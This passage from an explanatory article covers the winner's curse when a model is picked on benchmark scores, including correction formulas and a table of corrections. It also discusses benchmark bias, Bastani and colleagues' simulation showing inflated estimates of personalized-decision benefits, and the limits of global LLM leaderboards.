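The left side is the chance that a candidate with true value μ scores at least x, given that it scores above L. Setting this chance to one half and solving for μ gives an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low. The estimate requires no prior, and the number of candidates affects it only through the runner-up's score.

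The table shows the correction when the standard error is 2 points.

| Winner's lead | Amount subtracted |
|---|---|
| 4.0 points | 0.1 |
| 2.0 points | 0.6 |
| 1.0 point | 2.1 |
| 0.5 points | 5.1 |
| 0.2 points | 13.7 |

The correction is rightly close to zero when the winner's lead is large, but it is far too large when the lead is very small. It subtracts 13.7 points from a winner that leads by 0.2 points, though even the best of ten equally good models would score only about 3 points too high on average. Two equally good models would finish that close about 6% of the time, so the problem isn't rare.

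Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey therefore also propose a hybrid method, which prevents the most extreme results by limiting the correction with a confidence interval wide enough to cover all the candidates at once. Xu and colleagues point out another drawback, which is that this kind of method needs a separate derivation for each selection rule. The formula above works for picking the highest score, but not for a loop that rewrites a prompt twenty times.

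### When the test measures the wrong thing

All these corrections deal with luck in the scores, so none of them helps if the benchmark differs systematically from the work the model will do.

Suppose ten models would be equally useful to a company, but a benchmark favors some of them because its tasks resemble their training data. If these advantages average zero and have a standard deviation of 3 points, the model with the highest benchmark score will do about 4.6 points worse for the company than its score suggests, however many items the benchmark has. Its score would also be inflated on new items from the same benchmark, because they favor the same models.

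*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) demonstrates a related problem in decisions tailored to individuals. Researchers often train a statistical model to predict how each person would do under each option, assign each person the option with the best prediction, and then use predictions again to estimate the benefit. Of 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that reported such benefits, 53 relied on predictions in this way.

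To test the method, Bastani and colleagues simulated a program that assigns refugees to cities where they are likely to find work. They designed the data so that no assignment could do better than a random one. Using the standard method, they still estimated employment gains of about 60%, within the 22% to 75% range in published studies of real programs. This doesn't show that the real programs failed. After seeing the criticism, one of the teams behind those studies developed estimates that don't depend on predicted outcomes, to check whether the gains were real.

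Splitting the data doesn't solve this problem. If the prediction model that makes the assignments and the one that evaluates them leave out the same important factor, both will overrate the same assignments, even if the developer trains them on separate data. More data doesn't help either, because the error doesn't come from a small sample.

Choosing one AI model for everyone avoids this problem, since the company can run the model and score its actual answers. Bastani and colleagues note the same exception for A/B tests, which compare a few options by giving each to a random group. The risk is greater when a company sends each request to the model it predicts will answer best. If its predictions overrate one model on legal questions, the system will send those questions to that model and forecast a benefit that doesn't exist. The company can detect this by scoring the answers the system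 gives.

A single overall ranking can also hide differences between users. Moondra, Chughtai and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, analyzed about 89,000 comparisons of 52 models from the Arena, in 116 languages. Nearly two thirds of the decisive votes canceled each other out. Collecting more votes would make the overall ranking more precise but wouldn't show a company which model its own users prefer. To learn that, the company needs test items drawn from its own work. It may have only a few dozen, and if it chooses the model that scores highest on so few items, that score will again greatly overstate how good the model is.
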